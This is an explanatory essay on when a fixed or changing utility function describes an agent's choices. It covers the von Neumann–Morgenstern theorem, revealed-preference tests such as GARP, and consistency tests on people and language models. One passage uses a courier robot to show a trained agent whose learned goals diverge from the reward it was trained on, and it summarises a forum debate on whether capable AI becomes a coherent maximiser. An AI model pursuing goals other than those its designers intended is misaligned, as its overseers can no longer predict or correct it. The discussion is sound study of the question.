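# When a utility function, fixed or changing, describes an agent's decisions

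## What does it mean to say that an agent has a utility function?

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. An agent here is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, an animal, a firm, or a program. Economists use utility functions to model shoppers and investors, philosophers use them to work out what a rational person ought to choose, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to describe what a machine tends to bring about. If an agent always chooses the option with the highest number, or the highest average number when chance is involved, then one formula can summarize a very long list of choices. The formula is useful mainly because it also lets people predict choices that nobody has yet observed.

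Not every agent has such a formula, and whether agents that learned their behaviour have one is disputed. A fixed utility function stays the same at all times and in all contexts, while a dynamic one varies with time, context or the agent's internal state. People who study learned behaviour disagree about which of these describes it better, and about whether a function that can vary so freely still predicts anything.

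### The courier robot

A robot carries parcels between the buildings of a campus. Its makers trained it by trial and error in a simulator rather than writing its decisions by hand. Whenever it passes the depot, it can take one more parcel, which uses some battery charge, or leave the parcel and keep the charge. An observer at the depot takes notes. She cannot see the robot's software, but she can see the charge each parcel requires, which is listed on it, and whether the robot takes the parcel.

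Suppose that in the first week the robot takes every parcel with a listed cost below 6 percentage points of charge and leaves every parcel above that. The observer can write down

U = 6 × (parcels delivered) + (percentage points of charge left)

and every choice in her notebook has a higher U than its alternative. A parcel that costs 5 points adds 1 to the total, and a parcel that costs 7 would take 1 away. The figure 6 is the robot's exchange rate, meaning how much of one good an agent gives up for a unit of another.

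Then the weather turns cold and the robot starts refusing anything above 3 points. The observer could settle on a compromise rate of 4 or 5 and accept some wrong predictions. She could write one rate for warm days and another for cold ones, which would make the function dynamic. Or she may have been scoring the wrong things. If cold drains the battery on the way home, the robot's choices may have tracked its chance of reaching the charger all along, and one fixed function that also counts a safe return would cover both weeks. That repair changes the function's domain, the set of things it assigns numbers to. If nothing works, she can copy out the notebook, which records the robot's past choices accurately but doesn't predict new ones.

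### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Decision theorists define utility in terms of a simpler notion, preference. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), A ⪯ B means that the agent considers option B at least as preferable as option A. The agent strictly prefers B (A ≺ B) when A ⪯ B holds but B ⪯ A does not, and is indifferent (A ∼ B) when A ⪯ B and B ⪯ A both hold.

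Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice. Many economists work instead with revealed preference, which is inferred from what the agent chose when something else was available. The observer at the depot has only the robot's choices as evidence, so for her "the robot prefers B" can mean only that it takes B when it could have had A.

A function u represents a set of preferences when u(A) ≤ u(B) holds exactly when A ⪯ B does. If the list of options is finite, such a function exists if and only if the agent can compare every pair and its comparisons are transitive, so that the options can be ranked from worst to best. This utility function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of its numbers matters, so the values 1, 2, 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 2, 3000.

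Ordinal numbers show only how outcomes are ranked, so their averages can't establish which gamble is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one coin toss leads to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but it raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now looks better.

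To predict choices under risk the observer needs a cardinal utility function, one in which the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes mean something as well as their order. Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later took up, the idea of measuring those gaps with lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

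EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Suppose the courier's shift can end in one of three ways. On the flat route, the robot delivers 8 parcels and comes home with 20 per cent charge. If it takes a shortcut over a hill and succeeds, it delivers 10 parcels and comes home with the same charge. If the shortcut fails, the battery dies after 2 parcels. The observer varies the shortcut's chance of success and finds that the robot switches from the flat route to the shortcut when that chance passes 0.9. If we assign a utility of 0 to the dead battery and 1 to the successful shortcut, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 at the switching point, so the flat route has a utility of 0.9.

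Her old formula would have wrongly predicted a switch at 0.82, because it scores the three endings at 12, 68 and 80, which puts the flat route about 82 per cent of the way from worst to best. The exchange rate of 6 is still correct, because stretching or bending the scale without changing its order doesn't change which sure outcomes the robot is indifferent between. But she has to bend the scale to predict the robot's choices involving gambles. An observer can therefore know exactly how a robot trades parcels against charge and still misjudge how it treats risk.

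### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far the observer has assumed that the robot ranks gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on preferences alone. Below, {pA, (1−p)B} is a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A, B and C may themselves be lotteries.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options. | A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A |
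| Transitivity | If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. | If A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ⪯ B ⪯ C, there is a p from 0 to 1 with {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. | A ⪯ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ⪯ {pB, (1−p)C}, for every C and every p above 0 and up to 1 |

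Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This is a representation theorem, which is a proof that choices obeying certain rules can be described as maximising some utility function. The theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes, preferences over every mixture of them, and an agent that treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall odds.

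The proof follows the same steps as the hill experiment. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, every other outcome is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The result is a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best equals the original lottery's expected utility. The better of two lotteries is therefore the one that gives the higher chance of the best outcome after this replacement.

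The observer's only free choices in the procedure were the 0 and the 1. If the observer had given the dead battery 1 and the successful shortcut 5, the flat route would have come out at 4.6, nine tenths of the way from 1 to 5. If the expected value of u represents the agent's preferences over lotteries, then so does the expected value of any function u′ = a·u + b with a positive, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. They have different zero points and degree sizes, but the larger of two temperature gaps is larger on both. So it is meaningless to call one outcome "twice as good" as another. Utilities also can't be compared between agents. If two couriers both rate the flat route at 0.9, that doesn't show which of them has more at stake.

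How much a theorem like this tells us about real agents depends on its axioms. Completeness holds almost automatically if preference means choice, because an agent that must choose will choose something. It is much less plausible if preference means judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which someone might be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

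The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. An agent that will swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C, will then pay to swap C back for A, and ends up where it started with less money. Some philosophers still see room for exceptions. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks, because those features stand out in each pairing. The buyer's three preferences may well form a cycle. John Broome answers that if the comparison changes what the buyer is getting, the description of the option should include it, and if it doesn't, the buyer has no reason to judge the option differently. The observer made the same move when she added the safe return to her list of outcomes. This move saves transitivity, but someone who may redescribe the options at will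 can save it from almost any counterexample.

Continuity may hold even when one of the outcomes is death, though it looks false there. Few people would say that they would risk their lives for $10 at any odds, but most would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and crossing a street carries a tiny risk of death.

The words "if and only if" in the independence axiom are easy to overlook, but a one-way version of the axiom would not guarantee a utility function. A robot could treat any chance of making a delivery, however small, as exactly as good as a certain delivery, and better than no chance. Mixing in a third option never reverses its rankings, so it would satisfy the one-way version. But no utility function fits the robot, because if a delivery has more utility than no delivery, a 50 per cent chance of one must have more expected utility than a 10 per cent chance, and the robot ranks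 the two equally.

People break independence too, and in a regular way. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953. In a version with 100 numbered tickets, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the $2,500 in the second. Written out as expected utilities, and with the shared 66 tickets subtracted from both sides, the first choice implies

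0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0)

and the second implies the same line with the sign reversed. No assignment of numbers to these three sums of money can satisfy both. Formal tests on choice data look for contradictions of this sort.

### Computing utilities, or acting as if

The theorem is about an agent's choices, not how the agent arrives at them. An agent that calculates expected utilities and picks the option with the highest satisfies the axioms, but so does an agent that makes the same choices by a different method. "The robot has a utility function" can therefore mean that the robot uses one internally or only that it behaves as if it did, and evidence that it behaves this way is only weak evidence that it uses one.

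One can take utilities and probabilities as basic and work out from them what an agent should prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utilities and probabilities from them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls the view that utilities are psychologically real "mentalistic" and the view that they merely represent preferences "behaviouristic". Philosophers tend towards the first view and economists towards the second. Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing agents, but that advice on how to choose requires the behaviouristic one.

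A utility function can also define the problem an agent is designed to solve, rather than describe the agent's mind or behaviour. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), a paper on designing programs for machines with limited computing power, uses a function U in this way to score whole histories of the world. The value of an agent f in an environment E is V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E)), the score of the history that results from running f in E. A design may contain an explicit representation of U but doesn't need one, so a courier built from a few crude rules could do very well on its designer's utility function while containing nothing that resembles it.

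### Reward, policy and fitted utility

Training adds another set of numbers that is easily confused with all of these. In reinforcement learning, the standard method for training agents by trial and error, a program scores the agent's actions with a numerical reward and adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The result is a policy, the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation it can meet. An observer may then try to fit a utility function to that policy, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning.

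Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, defines an agent's policy, world-model and utility separately. The policy π(a | h) gives the probability of action a after history h. The world-model describes how observations arise and how actions change the world. The utility u(τ) scores a complete trajectory τ, and an ideal maximiser uses the policy with the highest expected u(τ) according to its world-model. This definition does not include reward. Levine gives reward as one reason to expect maximising behaviour, since it builds an objective into training, but adds that a trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its effective utility, especially in conditions unlike those of its training.

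The courier can go wrong in this way. Suppose its makers gave it 10 points of reward per parcel and took away 1 point for each percentage point of charge used. Anyone reading the reward formula would expect an exchange rate of 10. But suppose the simulator drained the battery faster than the listings indicated, so that a parcel listed at 6 actually used 10. The best policy in training was then to refuse every parcel listed above 6. On the real campus the listings are accurate, but the robot still refuses parcels listed at 7, although the reward formula would score each of them at plus 3. The utility function that fits this policy has an exchange rate of 6, while the reward formula has a rate of 10.

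A utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is instead a mechanism that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a network is rewarded for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever routines led to that reward, such as recognising trash, heading for it and putting it away. The trained network may value tidiness, reward or neither, and we have to examine it to find out.

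Behaviour alone may not reveal an agent's utility function. The observer's notebook fits a robot that values a parcel at 6 points and trusts the listings, but it fits equally well a robot that values a parcel at 10 and "believes" that every listing understates the true drain by two fifths. Levine states the general result that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, and that nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does derive a unique set of probabilities, and a utility function unique up to scale and zero point, from an agent's preferences, but it assumes far more data. Savage's agent has preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including assignments that no one could ever carry out, such as getting a miserable wet stroll whether or not it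 rains. The observer can't learn such preferences by watching the depot for a week. She could narrow down the possibilities, but only by intervening, for example by correcting the listings the robot sees or offering it bets on the true drain.

### The dispute over strong coherence

DragonGod's forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (March 2023) named a property that much of the writing on AI risk takes for granted. A system is strongly coherent if its decisions are well described as choosing, at least approximately, the actions that maximise the expected value of "a single fixed utility function over states"; more loosely, it has final goals that never change. DragonGod held that humans and other animals are not strongly coherent and that systems produced by deep learning are unlikely to be. In DragonGod's view, their values are contextual influences on decisions, strengthened or weakened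 by past reinforcement, an idea taken from the shard theory of how learning forms values. DragonGod labelled all of this low-confidence speculation, and the replies were mixed. One commenter granted that strong coherence might be somewhat unnatural for current deep learning but still expected somebody to find a way to build an expected-utility maximiser, after which the earlier systems would hardly matter. Another expected any sufficiently capable agent to refine its context-dependent influences into something closer to a utility function, so as to get more of what it wants. DragonGod claimed that agents with changeable values would decline to rewrite themselves in this way, and a further commenter answered that they could still build maximisers without changing themselves. A middle position was that learned agents may resolve the conflicts among their values one at a time, yet never become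 maximisers in general, because the change would conflict with their existing values.

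## Which patterns of choice fit a single fixed utility function?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms cover every pair of lotteries, and no observer can offer an agent all of them. Economists can instead test a finite list of purchases. If they know the prices and budget the agent faced each time, they can work out whether one fixed utility function could have produced the whole list, without guessing its form.

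### From Samuelson to Afriat

Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. Under his weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another must not buy the second on a day when she could afford the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to chains, so that if her purchases reveal that she prefers x to y and y to z, no purchase may reveal that she prefers z to x.

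Consider an agent that spends 10 coins on two goods, once at each of two sets of prices.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

When the agent bought (2, 4), it could have bought (4, 2) and had 2 coins left, enough for another two thirds of a unit of each good. Any utility function that increases in both goods ranks this enlarged bundle above (4, 2). The agent could afford the enlarged bundle but bought (2, 4), so if it was maximising, U(2, 4) > U(4, 2). The same reasoning applied to the other purchase gives U(4, 2) > U(2, 4), so no utility function that increases in both goods fits both purchases. Without the requirement that utility increase in both goods, a function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any record, because every purchase would tie for best.

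Looking for contradictory pairs like this one is enough when there are two goods, but with three, an agent's choices can form a cycle even though no two purchases contradict each other. Suppose the agent has 2 coins and buys one unit of a single good each time. At prices (2, 1, 3) it buys the first good rather than the second, at (3, 2, 1) the second rather than the third, and at (1, 3, 2) the third rather than the first. Each time, the good it passes up costs half as much as the one it buys, and it can't afford the remaining good. WARP therefore holds, but no utility function can rank the three goods.

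The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out preference cycles of every length. An agent that buys bundle x_t at prices p_t directly reveals a preference for x_t over x_s if x_s costs no more at those prices (p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t). It reveals the preference indirectly if a chain of such comparisons leads from x_t to x_s. GARP requires that whenever the agent has revealed a preference for x_t over x_s, directly or indirectly, x_t cost at least as much as x_s when the agent bought x_s.

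Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967, and Hal Varian later gave it its usual form. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, a paper on testing language models with representation theorems, states it as an equivalence between three claims:

1. The record satisfies GARP.
2. There are numbers u_t and λ_t, with every λ_t positive, such that u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t · p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of purchases s and t.
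3. There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that every purchase maximises within its budget.

In the second claim, u_t is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λ_t is roughly the extra utility one more coin would have given the agent then. These inequalities reduce the search for a utility function, which could have any shape, to a finite calculation. In the 10-coin example they require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

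When the inequalities have a solution, it gives a utility function U(x), which is the smallest of the values u_t + λ_t · p_t·(x − x_t) across all the purchases. Suppose the agent had bought (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle costs 10 at the prices the agent paid and 11 at the other prices, so neither purchase is evidence that the agent prefers one bundle to the other. Setting both u values to 0 and both λ values to 1 satisfies the inequalities and gives a utility function that fits both purchases, the smaller of x₁ + 2x₂ − 10 and 2x₁ + x₂ − 10.

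### Measuring a near miss

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one inconsistent choice in fifty is enough to fail it. The usual measure of how badly a record fails is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). For a given number e between 0 and 1, a comparison counts only if the rejected bundle was affordable with a fraction e of the money spent, that is, if p_t·x_s ≤ e · p_t·x_t. Lowering e discards comparisons, and the CCEI is the highest e at which no contradictions remain.

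In the 10-coin example, both comparisons have the form 8 ≤ 10e. If e is above 0.8, both hold and they contradict each other. Neither holds if e is below 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8. The agent wasted up to a fifth of its budget by choosing inconsistently.

A circle's CCEI depends on its weakest link, because the circle vanishes as soon as one link does. If one of the rejected bundles had cost 9.9 instead of 8, the CCEI would have risen to 0.99, even though the other purchase still passed up a saving of 2 coins. In a long record, the worst circle sets the score for the whole record.

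Andrews points out that ties cause a different problem, because they can make the CCEI equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the agent buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), as before, but buys (4, 3) at prices (2, 1) with a budget of 11. At the first prices both bundles cost exactly 10, so the agent revealed a weak preference for (2, 4). At the second prices (2, 4) cost only 8, so the agent revealed a strict preference for (4, 3). This violates GARP, but any e below 1 discards the tied comparison, so the CCEI is still 1. Andrews proves that this problem has probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range, the agent spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on that round's prices and income.

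### What a pass is worth

Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits, and usually a great many do. For the agent that bought (4, 3) and (3, 4), the solution above made the two bundles equally good. Raising u₂ to 0.5 also satisfies the inequalities and gives a function that ranks (3, 4) higher. Lowering u₂ to −0.5 gives one that ranks (4, 3) higher. All three functions fit the purchases, but they predict different choices if the agent is offered just these two bundles. More budgets would narrow the range, but a finite record never leaves just one function. Such a record also can't show that the agent's utility function isn't concave, because a concave function fits whenever any function that always leaves room for improvement does.

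A record can also pass because the test was too easy. If prices never change and only the budget grows, the budget lines don't cross, and every bundle on a higher line costs more than every bundle on a lower one. A choice from a higher line can then be revealed preferred to a choice from a lower one, but never the reverse. An agent that spends its whole budget therefore can't violate GARP, whatever it buys.

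A few crossing budget lines provide only a weak test of whether an agent's choices fit a fixed utility function. The two lines in the 10-coin example cross at (3⅓, 3⅓). An agent contradicts itself only if, on both lines, it picks a point in the third of the line that lies inside the other budget. An agent that chose points at random would do that with probability ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, so it would pass the test eight times out of nine.

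Stephen Bronars turned this reasoning into a standard check in 1987. The experimenter simulates agents that choose at random on the same budgets and counts how many violate GARP. With 25 well-spread budget lines, almost all do. But this check only measures how well the GARP test catches random choice. An agent that follows a crude, steady rule can pass the test on any number of budgets.

### How people do

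In the largest of these experiments, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (*Who Is (More) Rational?*, 2013) recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts on 25 randomly drawn budget lines. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of its two accounts, with equal odds, and paid €0.25 for each point in that account. The average CCEI was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a person's contradictions. In an earlier laboratory study with the same interface, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they faced a harder test with 50 lines.

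Consistency scores in the Dutch sample differed by 5.1 percentage points between young and old and by 3.3 between high and low incomes. Among 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the finances was associated with about 18 per cent more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. The estimate changed little when the researchers added further controls. This correlation can't establish that consistency makes people richer, but it is hard to explain if the score reflects only how accurately people used a mouse.

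A person can have a high CCEI and still choose badly. Someone who put every point in the first account, whatever the prices, would score exactly 1, because those choices maximise U = x₁. Since the two accounts were equally likely to pay, this person would often buy the more expensive of two equivalent gambles. Choi and colleagues looked for such mistakes by adding to each person's record its mirror image, with the accounts and their prices swapped. The average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

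Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed 50 choices by each of 154 people. The three goods were assets, each of which paid out in one of three possible states. People knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the other two divided the remaining two thirds. Only 20 of the 154 satisfied GARP exactly, but the median CCEI was 0.964. Everybody who violated GARP also violated WARP, so circles like the three-good one above hardly ever occurred without a pair of choices that directly contradicted each other.

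Most of these people were therefore close to maximising some utility function over bundles of assets. Far fewer were close to maximising expected utility, which here means the average of one function of money, u, over three equally likely states. Dembo and colleagues scored this on the same scale. Three quarters of the people scored above 0.92 for fitting some utility function, but only 28.6 per cent scored above 0.9 for expected utility, and nobody fit it exactly. One person kept nearly equal amounts in the two assets whose odds were unknown, and so was hardly exposed to the uncertainty. That person scored 0.943 for fitting some utility function and 0.660 for expected utility. A single fixed utility function describes such a person well if it can depend on all three payoffs at once, but not if it has to be a function of money averaged over equal odds.

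Assuming GARP can help predict people's choices even though few people satisfy it exactly. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, tested this on the same 154 people. They further trained Chronos-2, Amazon's general-purpose forecasting model, on purchases by 50,000 simulated shoppers, whose choices were random except that they obeyed GARP. The original and retrained models were then given each real person's first 35 choices and forecast the next ones. The extra training reduced the error by 31 per cent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 per cent over the next 5, 10 or 15.

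That is a solid gain, but consistency may not explain it. The simulated histories could also have taught the model how budgets work: spending must add up, and the same money buys fewer units at a higher price. The study lacks a comparison with a model trained on shoppers who kept to their budgets but violated GARP, which would separate the two explanations. Over ten choices, the forecasts got worse for 33 of the 154 people. Aguiar and Kashaev also report a mean CCEI of 0.870 for this group, which is too low to be compatible with the distribution Dembo and colleagues report for the same data.

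### How language models do

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the same kind of test to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The model spent 100 points on two goods in each of 25 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times for each of four pairs of goods. They also tested 347 people in the United States. Among simulated random choosers, 99.9 per cent violated GARP, so the test was hard to pass by chance. The table gives the average CCEI.

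| Goods | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, 11 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today or in a month | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or a stranger | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on all four pairs, and between 81 and 95 of its 100 runs had no violations. Its scores fell when the prompt gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", although the budgets were identical. They also fell when the model had to pick from 11 points on the budget line rather than name its own. People's scores also fell, but by less.

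Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to choices in the standard version, each with a weight α on one of the goods and a curvature ρ. For people, α ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and ρ from 0.33 to 0.98, depending on the goods. For GPT-3.5, α was always between 0.50 and 0.51 and ρ between 0.47 and 0.52. When both are one half, the function ranks bundles by √x_A + √x_B, and an agent that maximises it divides its points in exact proportion to the quoted rates. If a point buys 3 units of one good or 1 of the other, the agent spends 75 points on the first and 25 on the second.

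GPT-3.5 may have weighed the goods against each other, such as meat against tomatoes or its own money against a stranger's, or it may have applied an arithmetic rule that ignored what the goods were. Both would pass GARP. The arithmetic rule would depend on how the prompt quoted the rates, which would help explain why restating them made the choices so much less consistent. The study did not investigate the mechanism.

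GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the later evidence from budget tests is thin. Andrews, writing in August 2026, notes that two goods and 25 budgets make a fairly mild test for a system that can easily answer thousands of questions. He cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. He found no test of whether a language model's choices among risky assets fit subjective expected utility, in which one set of probabilities and one utility function account for every choice. Andrews also wants developers to use such tests in training, penalising a model by 1 − CCEI, but warns that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible goals. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, is more cautious about what passing shows, since results change with the prompt,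 the model version and the subject matter. Rawat considers the tests useful for diagnosing a trained system, but not evidence that it has a stable utility function.

### When the same choice comes out differently

GARP treats every reversal as a failure of the utility function. But a person who takes tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday may simply like them about equally, and a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Random utility models allow for this by adding noise to each option's utility:

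U_A = v_A + ε_A

The fixed part v_A stays the same, the random part ε_A changes from one occasion to the next, and the agent takes whichever option has the highest total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced a model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed noise. The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((v_A − v_B)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. The logit model assumes independent noise from a slightly different bell-shaped distribution, which gives simpler formulas for a pair and for a whole menu M:

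P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

P(A from M) = e^(v_A) / (sum of e^(v_B) over every option B in M)

Noise in an agent's choices helps show how strongly it prefers one option to another. If the agent picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, we learn that it prefers A and that the difference in utility is small compared with the noise. If it always picked A, we would learn only that it prefers A.

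Choice probabilities from these models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If the agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This is because v_A ≥ v_B ≥ v_C, so the gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the other two gaps, and a wider gap means a higher probability. For Thurstone's model, this requires s to be the same for every pair. In the logit model, the first two probabilities also determine the third exactly, because the odds multiply. If the agent picks A over B three times in four and B over C three times in four, the odds of picking A over C are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. Thurstone's model gives 91 per cent, so data on pairs will rarely distinguish the two models.

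Menus of three or more options distinguish logit from Thurstone models better than pairs do. Under logit, the ratio P(A from M)/P(B from M) equals e^(v_A − v_B), whatever else is on the menu. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, can lead to absurd predictions. Suppose the courier robot is equally likely to take a parcel for the library or go to its charger, and somebody adds a second, identical library parcel. Logit predicts that the robot will now go to the charger a third of the time. But if the robot is choosing between the library and the charger, it should still go to the charger half the time. A Thurstone model can predict this by giving both parcels the same noise.

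The most general random utility model makes no assumptions about the shape of the noise. On each occasion, the agent draws a complete ranking of the options from some fixed distribution and takes the top one available. This permits behaviour that looks intransitive. An agent that draws the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The model still makes testable predictions. For example, adding an option to a menu can never make the agent more likely to choose one that was already there.

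*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) tested this general model on menus of many sizes, unlike the studies that ask language models to compare outcomes two at a time. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose from sets of Apple Watches drawn from a list of 18. The 8,807 menus included every pair, every triple and 3 per cent of the larger sets of each size. Each language model answered every menu 2,000 times, with the watches in random order. Eighteen watches can be ranked in about 6.4 quadrillion ways, and the test measures the distance between the observed choice frequencies and the closest frequencies that some mixture of those rankings could produce.

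Both language models failed the test, with p-values that round to zero. The distance was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The result rejects every mixture of fixed rankings, including logit and Thurstone's model. It is less clear how much the failure matters in practice. With 2,000 answers per menu, the test can detect even slight departures. The distance adds up gaps over thousands of menus, so it can't show how badly a random utility model would predict choices from any one of them. Chang and colleagues could not reject random utility at the usual 5 per cent level for a pilot experiment in which people chose from 25 options (p = 0.14), but that experiment covered only 301 menus. Random variation around fixed preferences doesn't fully explain the two language models' choices, because their chance of picking a given watch depended on the other watches on offer in ways that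 no fixed mixture of rankings can reproduce.

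## What is a dynamic utility function, and does allowing one make the claim empty?

When fixed preferences fail a test, as they did for the two language models choosing watches, one can let the utility function change. If the agent with 10 coins has one utility function at the first set of prices and another at the second, its two purchases no longer contradict each other. Any other record of choices can be explained the same way, so a dynamic utility function is informative only if something limits how it changes.

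### Time, context and memory

The simplest kind of dynamic utility function, U_t(s), has a separate rule for scoring the outcome s at each time t. A contextual utility function, U(s, c), depends on the context c in which the agent chooses, such as the weather or the wording of a question. U_t(s) is the special case in which the context is the date. In a third kind, U(s, m), the score depends on an internal state m, such as hunger, habit or a trace of recent events, and a stated rule updates that state after each step:

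m_next = g(m, what the agent did, what it observed)

The courier robot's refusals in cold weather could fit a contextual function, U(s, c) = r(c) × (parcels) + (charge), where the exchange rate r is 6 on warm days and 3 on cold ones. They could also come from a memory of the weather. For example, the exchange rate could be 6 − 3m, where m is 0 after a long warm spell and each morning moves halfway towards 1 if the day is cold or halfway towards 0 if it is warm. The rate then falls to 4.5 on the first cold day and 3.75 on the second, and rises to 4.875 if the third day is warm. On that third day the robot would refuse a parcel listed at 5 points, although it took such parcels before the cold spell. Under the contextual function it would take the parcel, so offering one that day could distinguish the two explanations.

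A memory can in principle hold the agent's whole past, but Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how much it needs to hold when the agent plans over a limited number of periods. Two histories can share one value of m if they leave the world in the same physical state, if each possible plan has the same value to the agent after either history, and if both conditions still hold when any same further step is added to each. Merging all such histories gives the smallest memory that still lets the agent evaluate plans step by step. Any other memory that allows this must separate every pair of histories that this one separates. Under the halving rule, the robot needs to store only one number to summarize forty days of weather. If every detail of the past mattered to the robot, hardly any histories would merge, and its memory would be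 a copy of the record.

### Did the utility function really change?

An agent's exchange rate can change while its utility function stays fixed. Suppose the courier maximises

U = (parcels) + 10 ln(charge)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Near any given level of charge, one more point adds about 10/charge to U. At 10 per cent charge, a point is worth 1 parcel, and at 50 per cent it is worth only 0.2 of a parcel. This robot will give up about 9.5 per cent of whatever charge it has for one more delivery. If it reached the depot with 63 per cent charge in the warm week and 31.5 per cent in the cold one, it would have stopped taking parcels at 6 points and then at 3, exactly as the observer recorded.

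A change in the robot's beliefs would produce the same record. The robot might value a parcel at 6 points in all weather but expect cold to double the drain, so it would treat a listed drain of 3 as 6. Two interventions would distinguish these explanations. The table gives the highest listed drain the robot would accept on a cold day under each explanation.

| Explanation | Ordinary cold day | Battery first charged to 63 per cent | Robot's drain forecast reset to the listed figures |
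|---|---|---|---|
| Its utility changed: a parcel is worth 3 points in the cold | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Its belief changed: it expects cold to double the drain | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only its charge changed: the logarithmic function is fixed | 3 | 6 | 3 |

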